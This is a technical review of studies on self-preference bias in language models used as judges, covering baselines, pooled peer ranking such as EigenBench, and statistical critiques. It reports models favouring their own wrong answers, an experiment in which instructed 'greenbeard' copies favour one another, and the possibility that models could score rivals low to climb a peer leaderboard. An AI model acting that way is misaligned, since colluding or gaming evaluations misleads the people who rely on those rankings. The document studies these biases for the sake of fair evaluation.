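Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of wrong answers to questions it can solve, but only half of those to questions it can't. The judge and another model each fail 20 of 100 questions, and five of those failures are on the same questions. The judge will approve ten of its own 20 wrong answers. It will approve about four of the other model's 20: half of the five shared failures and a tenth of the other 15. The judge appears to favor itself, approving its own wrong answers two and a half times as often as the other model's, even though authorship has no effect on its verdicts.

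*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems and then predicted whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. The ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly approves its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly approves unrelated models' failures. It was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

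To check whether hard problems explained these ratios, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But this sorting controls only for difficulty that the judges share. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write a program that fits the misreading and then approve it because of the same misreading, while the other 11 judges find the program easy to mark. GPT-5 also marks 97 percent of tests correctly, so it rarely approves another model's failure by mistake. A modest number of false approvals for its own programs can therefore produce a very large ratio.

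The ratios are much smaller on IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as avoiding commas. None exceeds 1.5, and by the study's count only two differ significantly from 1. Perhaps a model that breaks a formatting rule has usually just slipped, so the error is weak evidence of whether the model can spot it afterwards.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, propose a more direct control, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. It has four steps:

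1. Find questions that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered rightly.
2. Have the judge choose between its own wrong answer and the reference answer, in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question by a third model, and have the judge choose again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over the questions and substitutes.

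For example, a judge might vote for its own wrong answer on 90 of the 200 questions it got wrong, or 45 percent. When a substitute's wrong answer replaces its own, the judge votes for the substitute's answer on 80, or 40 percent. Only the difference of five percentage points is evidence of self-preference. One would expect the other 80 votes, 89 percent of the 90, from this judge no matter who wrote the wrong answer.

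In terms of the social relations model, this method changes the target while keeping the judge and the question fixed. Let *v* be the chance that judge *i* picks model *j*'s wrong answer to question *q* over a given right answer:

$$v_{ijq} = a_{iq} + t_{jq} + s_i\,[j = i] + e_{ijq}$$

Here *a* is how easily a wrong answer to this question gets past this judge, *t* is how convincing model *j*'s wrong answer is to judges in general, *s* is the self effect, and *e* is everything else. Subtracting the chance for a substitute *k* gives

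$$v_{iiq} - v_{ikq} = s_i + (t_{iq} - t_{kq}) + (e_{iiq} - e_{ikq})$$

The term *a*, an interaction between judge and question, has now been removed. It can't be removed from a table of average scores, because those scores have already been averaged over questions. In such a table, the errors behind a model's self-rating all fall on questions where *a* is high for that model, so the excess looks like a self effect. Giving each judge its own slope doesn't solve the problem either, because a slope describes how well a judge separates answers across all questions.

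### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier lines of work: the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the comparisons with gold judgments, Panickssery's news summaries, and Mahbub and Feng's reading questions. For open-ended questions, an answer counts as "wrong" if it ranked lower in the reference judgment.

| Judge | Task | Picks own wrong answer | Excess over baseline (points) |
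|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH500 | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General chat | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General chat | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the tiny model whose high DBG score might have come from voting at random, picks other models' worse answers as often as its own, so its high score was not self-preference. Several large models still pick their own worse answers clearly more often than other models'. On MMLU all five Qwen judges do, and the gap grows from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. The earlier finding that larger models favour their own errors more therefore partly holds.

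The benefit of reasoning before voting is less certain. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduces harmful votes. After the baseline correction, reasoning lowered the excess for all five retested judges on MMLU but raised it for three of the five on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-14B's excess went from −2.8 to +18.4 points.

### What the 51 and 90 percent figures measure

The abstract reports that 51 percent of the examples in previous findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". The 89.6 percent is the part of the self-preference that the baseline accounts for, because the paper's conclusion puts the part that exceeds the baseline at only 10.4 percent, and the two figures add up to 100. The abstract's wording could easily be misread to mean that the surviving half of the findings contains nearly all the self-preference.

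The first figure is based on the number of significant findings, while the second measures the size of the effect. In the results table, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task (52 percent) have a significant excess, close to the abstract's 51 percent. A small excess can be significant if there are enough questions. In the invented example, suppose the judge picks only its own wrong answer on 24 questions and only the substitute's on 14. That difference is not quite significant. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, it would be highly significant, but the baseline would still account for 89 percent of the votes.

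The 10.4 percent figure also seems to leave out negative results. Weighted by the number of examples, the excesses in the table come to about 11 percent of the original total if the negative ones count as zero, and about 5 percent if they are subtracted.

The KAIST study of story selections, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cites this result as showing that evaluator uncertainty causes roughly 90 percent of measured self-preference. Of the two numbers, this is the right one to cite, but it needs two qualifications.

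The 90 percent is a share of the original measure, which counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer and makes no allowance for chance. A judge that flipped a coin would score 50 percent, so most of the measure should disappear under any sensible control. A self effect from a round robin, or from the regression in *Play Favorites*, would not necessarily shrink by 90 percent, because those methods have already removed leniency and the target effect.

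The word "uncertainty" is also too narrow, because the baseline removes confident mistakes as well as guesses. Roytburg and colleagues support the term by reporting that judges who vote less decisively on their own wrong answers also do so on substitutes' wrong answers, with a correlation of .85. But when the right MMLU answers came from the very small Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own wrong answers 88.9 percent of the time and substitutes' wrong answers 90.3 percent. An unsure judge would have chosen the wrong answer closer to half the time. This judge was consistently wrong, about as often whoever had written the wrong answer, perhaps because the small model explained its right answers badly.

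### When the substitute misleads

The subtraction leaves *t<sub>iq</sub>* − *t<sub>kq</sub>*, the difference in how convincing the two wrong answers are. An answer key shows that both are wrong, but not that they are equally convincing. If the judge has made a subtle error and the substitute an obvious one, even an unbiased judge will pick its own answer more often, and this will be counted as self-preference. If the substitute's answer is more convincing, the method may miss real self-preference.

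The second problem probably affects the news summaries. GPT-4's substitutes were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. GPT-4 chose its own lower-ranked XSum summaries 47 percent of the time and the substitutes' 70 percent of the time. A judge that chose only on quality would do the same if the newer models write better summaries, so the negative excess doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, or even that it is neutral.

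Roytburg and colleagues tested two stricter ways of choosing substitutes. One accepts only answers that reach the same wrong conclusion as the judge, and the other uses only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. These are the average excesses over the three tests with answer keys, in percentage points:

| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong conclusion | Closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
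| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.2 | −4.8 | −6.1 |

They consider the three versions consistent because the direction of the effect rarely changes. But its size changes a good deal, most of all for the strong judges, where self-preference seems most likely. Strong models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer questions to test them on and fewer substitutes that failed the same questions.

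The stricter rules also change what the method measures. A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it still agrees with the conclusion, as Mahbub and Feng suggested, or because it prefers the wording. Both reasons count as self-preference when substitutes are chosen freely, but only the second does when the substitute must reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Pairs that a panel scores as equal

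The baseline compares two wrong answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead look for pairs of equally good answers, so their method also works without an answer key. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each of the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Two answers to the same request count as equally good if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.

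Each model then votes on pairs that contain its own answer. A vote counts only if the model picks its own answer in both orders. For comparison, the model votes on equal pairs by two other models, with one answer named in advance as the target. Self-preference is the rate at which it picks its own answer minus the rate at which it picks the target.

| Judge | Own answer, both orders | Outside target, both orders | Difference (points) |
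|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favour their own answers, nine significantly favour other models' answers, and three show no clear preference. The 95 percent interval runs from 26 to 35 points for LongCat and from −27 to −18 for Claude.

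Under the definition Yang and colleagues give, subtracting the outside rate can't remove general preferences for length or style, although they say it does. The set of outside pairs includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the target. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, only one of these two entries counts towards the rate. The outside rate is therefore always half the share of consistent votes, whichever style the judge prefers. Subtracting it corrects for judges that change their vote with the order, but a judge that likes long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself.

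The study also tests whether capable judges are fairer. Each model voted on 100 pairs whose benchmark scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and 13 models picked the better answer at least 80 percent of the time. Of these, six clearly favour themselves, four clearly favour others and three are close to neutral, so being able to recognise a good answer evidently does not make a judge neutral about its own.

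The study doesn't show that better judges are more biased. Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. The 13 capable judges scored between 81 and 87 percent on the voting test, but the margin of error on 100 pairs is about seven points, so the test can't rank them. Larger models favoured themselves more on the questions with answer keys, but that pattern does not appear here.

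### Who decides that two answers are equal

Pairs count as equal in quality when GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them as equal. If both models undervalue something LongCat does well by half a point, the answers they score as equal to LongCat's will be half a point worse, and any fair judge should vote for LongCat's. LongCat's own vote for its answer would then be classed as self-preference even though it was correct. The method therefore has the same circularity as a round robin or a set of gold judgments.

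Noise in the benchmark scores adds to the problem. The two benchmark judges' scores for the same answer differ by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. As with the noisy human scores in *Play Favorites*, this noise will make an unbiased strong judge seem to favour itself and an unbiased weak one seem biased against itself. That could explain some of the negative results for small models, but not Claude's, because Claude's answers scored highly.

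As a partial check, three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, with difficult cases favoured in the selection. Their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8 percent of pairs. This supports the method on average, but the estimate for a single model could still be wrong if the mismatches mostly favoured or penalised that model. Widening the allowed gap from zero to 0.75 points lowered LongCat's self-preference only from 33.6 to 26.6 points, so the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. However, the same two judges set the scores at every cutoff.

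Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to the benchmark judges, and say they excluded those judges' families. However, two of the 20 models are Gemma models from Google, which also makes Gemini, one of the benchmark judges. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the answers paired with them as "equal" are really better, and Gemma's self-preference of 15 to 18 points is an underestimate.

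The KAIST researchers matched selections on each judge's own blind scores to avoid using an outside panel, but this also removes any self-preference already in those scores. A better check for LongCat would be to have the other 19 models vote on the same pairs. If they also choose LongCat's answers about three-quarters of the time, the two benchmark judges have underrated LongCat. If they split evenly, the preference is specific to LongCat.

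## Models judge how well one another follow a set of values

Reasonable judges may disagree about whether an answer is kind without any of them being wrong. Matching answers of equal quality doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that every judge should value the same things. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another on questions like kindness and pools their verdicts into one score per model.

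The method needs a group of models, a set of scenarios and a "constitution", which is a list of criteria for some value. The kindness constitution has eight criteria, such as whether an answer shows real caring or only a display of it. One round works like this:

1. Two models answer a scenario, usually a question from the online forum AskReddit, such as "What's the purpose of life?" They do not know that anyone will judge their answers.
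2. A randomly drawn judge sees both answers without names and writes a reflection on each. It then picks the better answer on each criterion or declares a tie.
3. The judge compares the answers again in reverse order. If it now picks the other answer, both votes become ties.

The reflections make judges less sensitive to answer order. Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 40 percent of pairs without them and in 26 percent with them. The random draw can pick a model to judge its own answer, so the pooled scores include self-votes.

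### From votes to pooled scores

From the votes, Chang and colleagues estimate a strength *s<sub>ij</sub>* for each judge *i* and model *j*. Leaving ties aside, the judge prefers model *j* to model *k* with odds of *s<sub>ij</sub>* to *s<sub>ik</sub>*. Dividing each strength by the judge's total gives the judge's "trust" in that model:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_l s_{il}}$$

This is the chance that the judge would pick model *j*'s answer as the best of all the answers to a scenario. (The full formula has another term for ties, which evens out the shares.)

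As in other votes between two answers, a judge's leniency has no effect on the result, but judges still differ in how widely they spread their scores. Each judge divides one unit of trust among the models. A discerning judge gives most of it to a few favourites, while an undiscerning one divides it evenly. The method also can't detect a change that all the models share, so their scores would stay the same if they all became equally unkind.

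EigenTrust then pools the shares. Sepandar Kamvar and colleagues devised it in 2003 to rate the members of file-sharing networks, and it resembles PageRank, which rates web pages by the links they receive. Each model's score is the average trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the judges:

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

The definition looks circular, but it has a unique solution as long as no group of judges keeps all its trust to itself. Here is a hypothetical example with three models, with self-votes in bold:

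| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| Plain average | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| EigenTrust score | 0.381 | 0.333 | 0.286 |

The calculation starts by giving each judge a weight of one third, which produces the plain averages. With those averages as the new weights, A's score becomes 0.367 × 0.50 + 0.333 × 0.40 + 0.300 × 0.20 = 0.377. Another round gives 0.380, and the scores soon settle at 8/21, 7/21 and 6/21.

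EigenTrust gives less weight to self-preference in models that the other judges rate low and more to self-preference in models they rate highly, so C's high vote for itself now counts for less and A's counts for more. A and B each receive a total of 0.60 from the other two judges, so A leads only because of its vote for itself. Removing the self-votes on the diagonal and rescaling each row to sum to 1 puts B first with 0.375, ahead of A with 0.357 and C with 0.268.

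### Scores on three constitutions

The published scores are on the Elo scale used in chess, where 1500 means an equal share of the trust. Chang and colleagues collected about 30,000 comparisons for each of three constitutions:

| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
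| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

Kimi comes first on deep ecology, which values nature for its own sake, and last on conservatism, while Grok does the opposite. So the judges are responding to the constitution, not only to how well an answer is written. Their scores also differ from the models' self-ratings. On a kindness scale from 1 to 7, Grok gave itself a 7 and Claude gave itself 6.13, the lowest of the eight models, although the judges' scores rank Claude third and Grok sixth.

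In another experiment, five language models each ran without a persona and with four personas: utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in kindness scores and the language model for 21 percent. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

The 21 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language model would explain 4/24 of the variance on average, or 17 percent, even if the 25 scores were shuffled at random. The chance share would be smaller if the personas had much the same effect on all five models, but the calculation doesn't test this. It attributes all variation within a language model to the persona, including any effect that a persona has on only that model. The split also depends on the choice of personas, and a deliberately cruel one would presumably raise the persona's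 share.

### How much the weights matter

In a full table, a model's plain average minus the mean share of 1/*N* is its target effect. EigenTrust adds a second term:

$$t_j = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ij}}_{\text{plain average}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \left(t_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)T_{ij}}_{\text{effect of the weights}}$$

The second term is positive if highly rated judges trust the model more than other judges do. Converting the kindness scores back into shares gives Gemini a weight of 0.168 and Llama 0.086, so the most trusted judge counts about twice as much as the least trusted. If the judges' trust in a middling model ranges from 0.08 to 0.18, the kindness weights can move its score at most 0.01 from its plain average, or about 13 Elo points. That could reorder Kimi, GPT and Grok, which are within nine points of one another, but it could not move Llama into first place.

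The argument for weighting depends on the premise that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also better at judging how well other models follow it. Chang and colleagues think this is plausible for kindness but doubt it for plain speaking.

An older study gives some reason to doubt the premise for emotional intelligence too. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models answered 100 dilemmas about personal conflicts and judged one another's answers. A model's success at the task correlated only weakly with its qualities as a judge, such as whether its verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4 Turbo finished third but was consistent in only 38.5 percent of comparisons, while Mistral Large finished 15th and was consistent in 72.5 percent. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so these results don't refute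 the premise, but they don't support giving the best performers more votes.

### Relatives that vote for one another

Weighting also amplifies favouritism within a family of related models. Suppose *k* of *n* equally good models are related. Outsiders trust all models equally, but each relative moves an extra share ε of its trust from outsiders to the family. The family's combined score is then

$$F_{\text{plain}} = \frac{k}{n}(1+\varepsilon) \qquad\qquad F_{\text{EigenTrust}} = \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

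Under EigenTrust, the extra votes raise the relatives' scores, and the higher scores give their next votes more weight. With three relatives among eight models and ε = 0.2, each relative leads each outsider by 54 Elo points under plain averaging and by 67 under EigenTrust. If the relatives trust only one another, they get 61 percent of the total score under plain averaging and all of it under EigenTrust.

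Chang and colleagues explain the second result with a thought experiment in which each judge picks the next judge, choosing the model whose answers it rates highest. A model's score is the proportion of time it spends as judge. If models in one family pick only each other, then once one of them becomes judge, every later judge also comes from that family.

Chang and colleagues tested this danger with an extreme case, the "greenbeard effect". In evolutionary biology, a greenbeard gene gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. The researchers told between zero and five copies of GPT-4.1 Mini, the greenbeards, to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. Three copies with ordinary personas made up the rest of the group. The greenbeards' scores rose quickly as their number grew, although they did not always favour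 one another as instructed. Chang and colleagues expect that more obedient greenbeards would dominate once they became a majority.

The three ordinary models' scores hardly changed, which the researchers present as a sign of robustness. But they had rescaled those three scores to a fixed average, so the result shows only that the greenbeards did not disturb the order among the other models. It does not show that the method can stop a family of models from pushing itself to the top. A real family could do that without a code word if its members already favor one another's style.

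Other tests are more reassuring about ordinary groups. Adding Claude 3.5 Haiku to a group raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 1530 to 1543, but adding Sonnet lowered Haiku's score from 1427 to 1420, so the two did not both gain from being in the same group. When five models each wrote their own version of the conservatism constitution, no model's score varied by more than 16 points (one standard deviation), and models gained no apparent advantage from having written the constitution.

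Changing the scenarios had a larger effect. When prompts that volunteers had written for a chatbot replaced the AskReddit questions, Grok's kindness score rose from 1468 to 1559, and GPT-4.1's fell from 1478 to 1403, which moved it from third of five to last. These shifts are larger than most gaps in the main table, so a kindness score describes a model's behaviour on a particular set of questions. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the scores relatively consistent.

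Favouritism could also affect a test of character training, which tries to give a model a lasting personality. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a "loving" constitution, the lowest of six models. A copy prompted with that constitution scored 1579 and a copy trained on it scored 1573, but both copies were also judges. For favouritism alone to explain their scores, the two would have to give themselves and each other 69 percent of their trust while the other four judges rated the models equally. The training probably worked, but favouritism may explain some of the gain.

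### Agreement without a right answer

When there is no right answer, a target effect measures what the panel agrees on. A relationship effect may then reflect a difference in values, which a researcher might want to keep rather than average out.

EigenBench has a way to describe such differences. It gives each judge a list of numbers *u<sub>i</sub>*, called its lens, for how much it cares about each aspect of the constitution. Each model also has a disposition *v<sub>j</sub>*, which places its answers on the same aspects. The logarithm of the strength is the product of the two. With the dispositions centred on zero, it splits into

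$$u_i \cdot v_j = \underbrace{\bar{u} \cdot v_j}_{\text{target effect}} + \underbrace{(u_i - \bar{u}) \cdot v_j}_{\text{relationship effect}}$$

With one aspect, all judges rank the models the same way and differ only in how sharply they separate them, as in the slope model fitted to *CyclicJudge*. With more aspects, judges can rank the models differently. In a run with 37 models, predictions of unseen votes kept improving up to about 30 aspects, so the judges' differences were too regular to be chance. The differences could still be biases, such as a consistent preference for long answers.

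The clearest case of a difference in values is Claude 3.5 Haiku playing 20 historical figures. It applied the same kindness constitution each time, but its lenses ranged from secular personas, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. These personas interpret kindness differently, so it would be a mistake to treat their differences as measurement error.

The formula also covers the innocent self-preference suggested for Claude on MindEval, where a model uses its own interpretation of the rubric both to act and to judge. For a judge's own answers, the relationship effect is (*u<sub>i</sub>* − *ū*) · *v<sub>i</sub>*, which is positive in this case. The model would favour another model that acted the same way just as much.

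To compare the models with people, Chang and colleagues had seven volunteers, some of them co-authors, judge about 50 scenarios each. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in their trust shares, which gives a number from 0 (identical) to 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models approximate people about as well as people approximate one another.

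The first figure includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it rises to 0.37, so the models were somewhat closer to people than people were to each other. Part of that difference may be noise, because each person's shares come from few votes. Neither figure shows close agreement. The models' pooled kindness scores are only 0.19 from an even split, in which every model gets the same share.

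People can also join the panel as judges. The researchers reserved part of the weight for two volunteers and varied how much each received. The models' scores alone generally fell between the two volunteers' scores, so moving the result closer to one volunteer's scores would have moved it away from the other's.

In a test with known answers, 15 models judged one another's choices on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, without seeing the answer key. The pooled ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of .77 with the ranking by accuracy. It placed Kimi K2 eighth, though that model was third in accuracy, and Qwen3 Next 80B first, though it was fourth. The scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so the judges had fairly similar weights, and the result supports pooling many judges more than weighting them. The result also may not carry over to values, because models that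 agree about kindness may simply have had similar training, whereas models that know some chemistry converge on the right option because it is right.

### Ranking with and without self-votes

The Language Model Council has 20 judges, so a model's vote on itself is only a twentieth of its score, and the rankings stayed similar without self-graded comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that 12 of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did, but 20 coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads a quarter of the time. Leniency can still affect their measure, because the judges compared every answer with one from the same reference model, Qwen1.5-32B. A judge that tended to rate the reference model's answers poorly would give high scores to all models, including itself.

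Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, used only six models, three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models. Each model ranked all six anonymous answers to a question, including its own. The Kemeny–Young method then found the order that contradicts the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences. To remove self-votes, the researchers deleted each model from its own ranking, which leaves four judges to decide between any two models. These are the average ranks on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where 1 is best:

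| Model | Own rank for itself | Other models' rank for it | Pooled with self-votes | Pooled without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 2.08 | 2.74 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.22 | 2.55 | 2.37 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.63 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 3.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.88 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3.65 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.02 | 5.07 | 5.37 | 5.29 |

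Removing self-votes moves Sonnet into first place on this question set, the only one of the study's ten where the winner changes. Removing them leaves the order unchanged in six sets and swaps two adjacent models in the other four, including this one. Gao and colleagues conclude that pooling greatly reduces the influence of self-preference. They also found that the pooled ranking matched human preferences at least as well with self-votes as without them.

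The size of a model's self-preference does not predict how much it gains from its self-votes. Haiku ranked itself higher than the other judges ranked it on all ten sets, by 0.66 places on average, yet removing self-votes hardly changed its position because the others agreed that it belonged near the bottom and outvoted it. Removing self-votes lowered the November GPT-4o on all ten sets, by about a quarter of a place, because it was often so close to a rival that one vote could decide their order. Pooling by rank also limits the effect of exaggeration, since a model that puts itself first casts only one vote against each rival, however far ahead it rates itself.

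Models ranked themselves higher than the other models ranked them in 43 of the 60 combinations of model and question set, although Gao and colleagues say that models do this consistently. Sonnet ranked itself lower than the others ranked it on seven of the ten question sets.

In *Agents-as-Peers*, 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered them all and judged the answers. As a check on the method, the models also judged answers to 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with an answer key. Accuracy on those questions correlated .904 with scores from other models but only .538 with self-scores. *Agents-as-Peers* cites this difference as support for leaving self-ratings out of its ranking.

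Self-preference may not be the main reason for that difference. Self-scores include each judge's own leniency, while a peer score averages over 11 judges. On the models' own questions, more lenient judges tended to receive lower peer scores, a case of negative generalized reciprocity. The correlation was −.685, though with 12 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.90 to −.18. If the same was true on TruthfulQA, strong models gave themselves low scores partly because they gave everyone low scores. Subtracting each judge's leniency would show how much of the difference remains.

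The missing diagonal biased the plain averages only slightly in this panel. Adjusting for each judge's estimated severity moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

A model that can't vote for itself can still improve its rank by giving its rivals low scores. The 12 models were not told to win, but developers could train future models to do well on such a leaderboard. One remedy, from research on how people can choose prize-winners from among themselves, is to divide the models into groups and let each model score only those outside its group.
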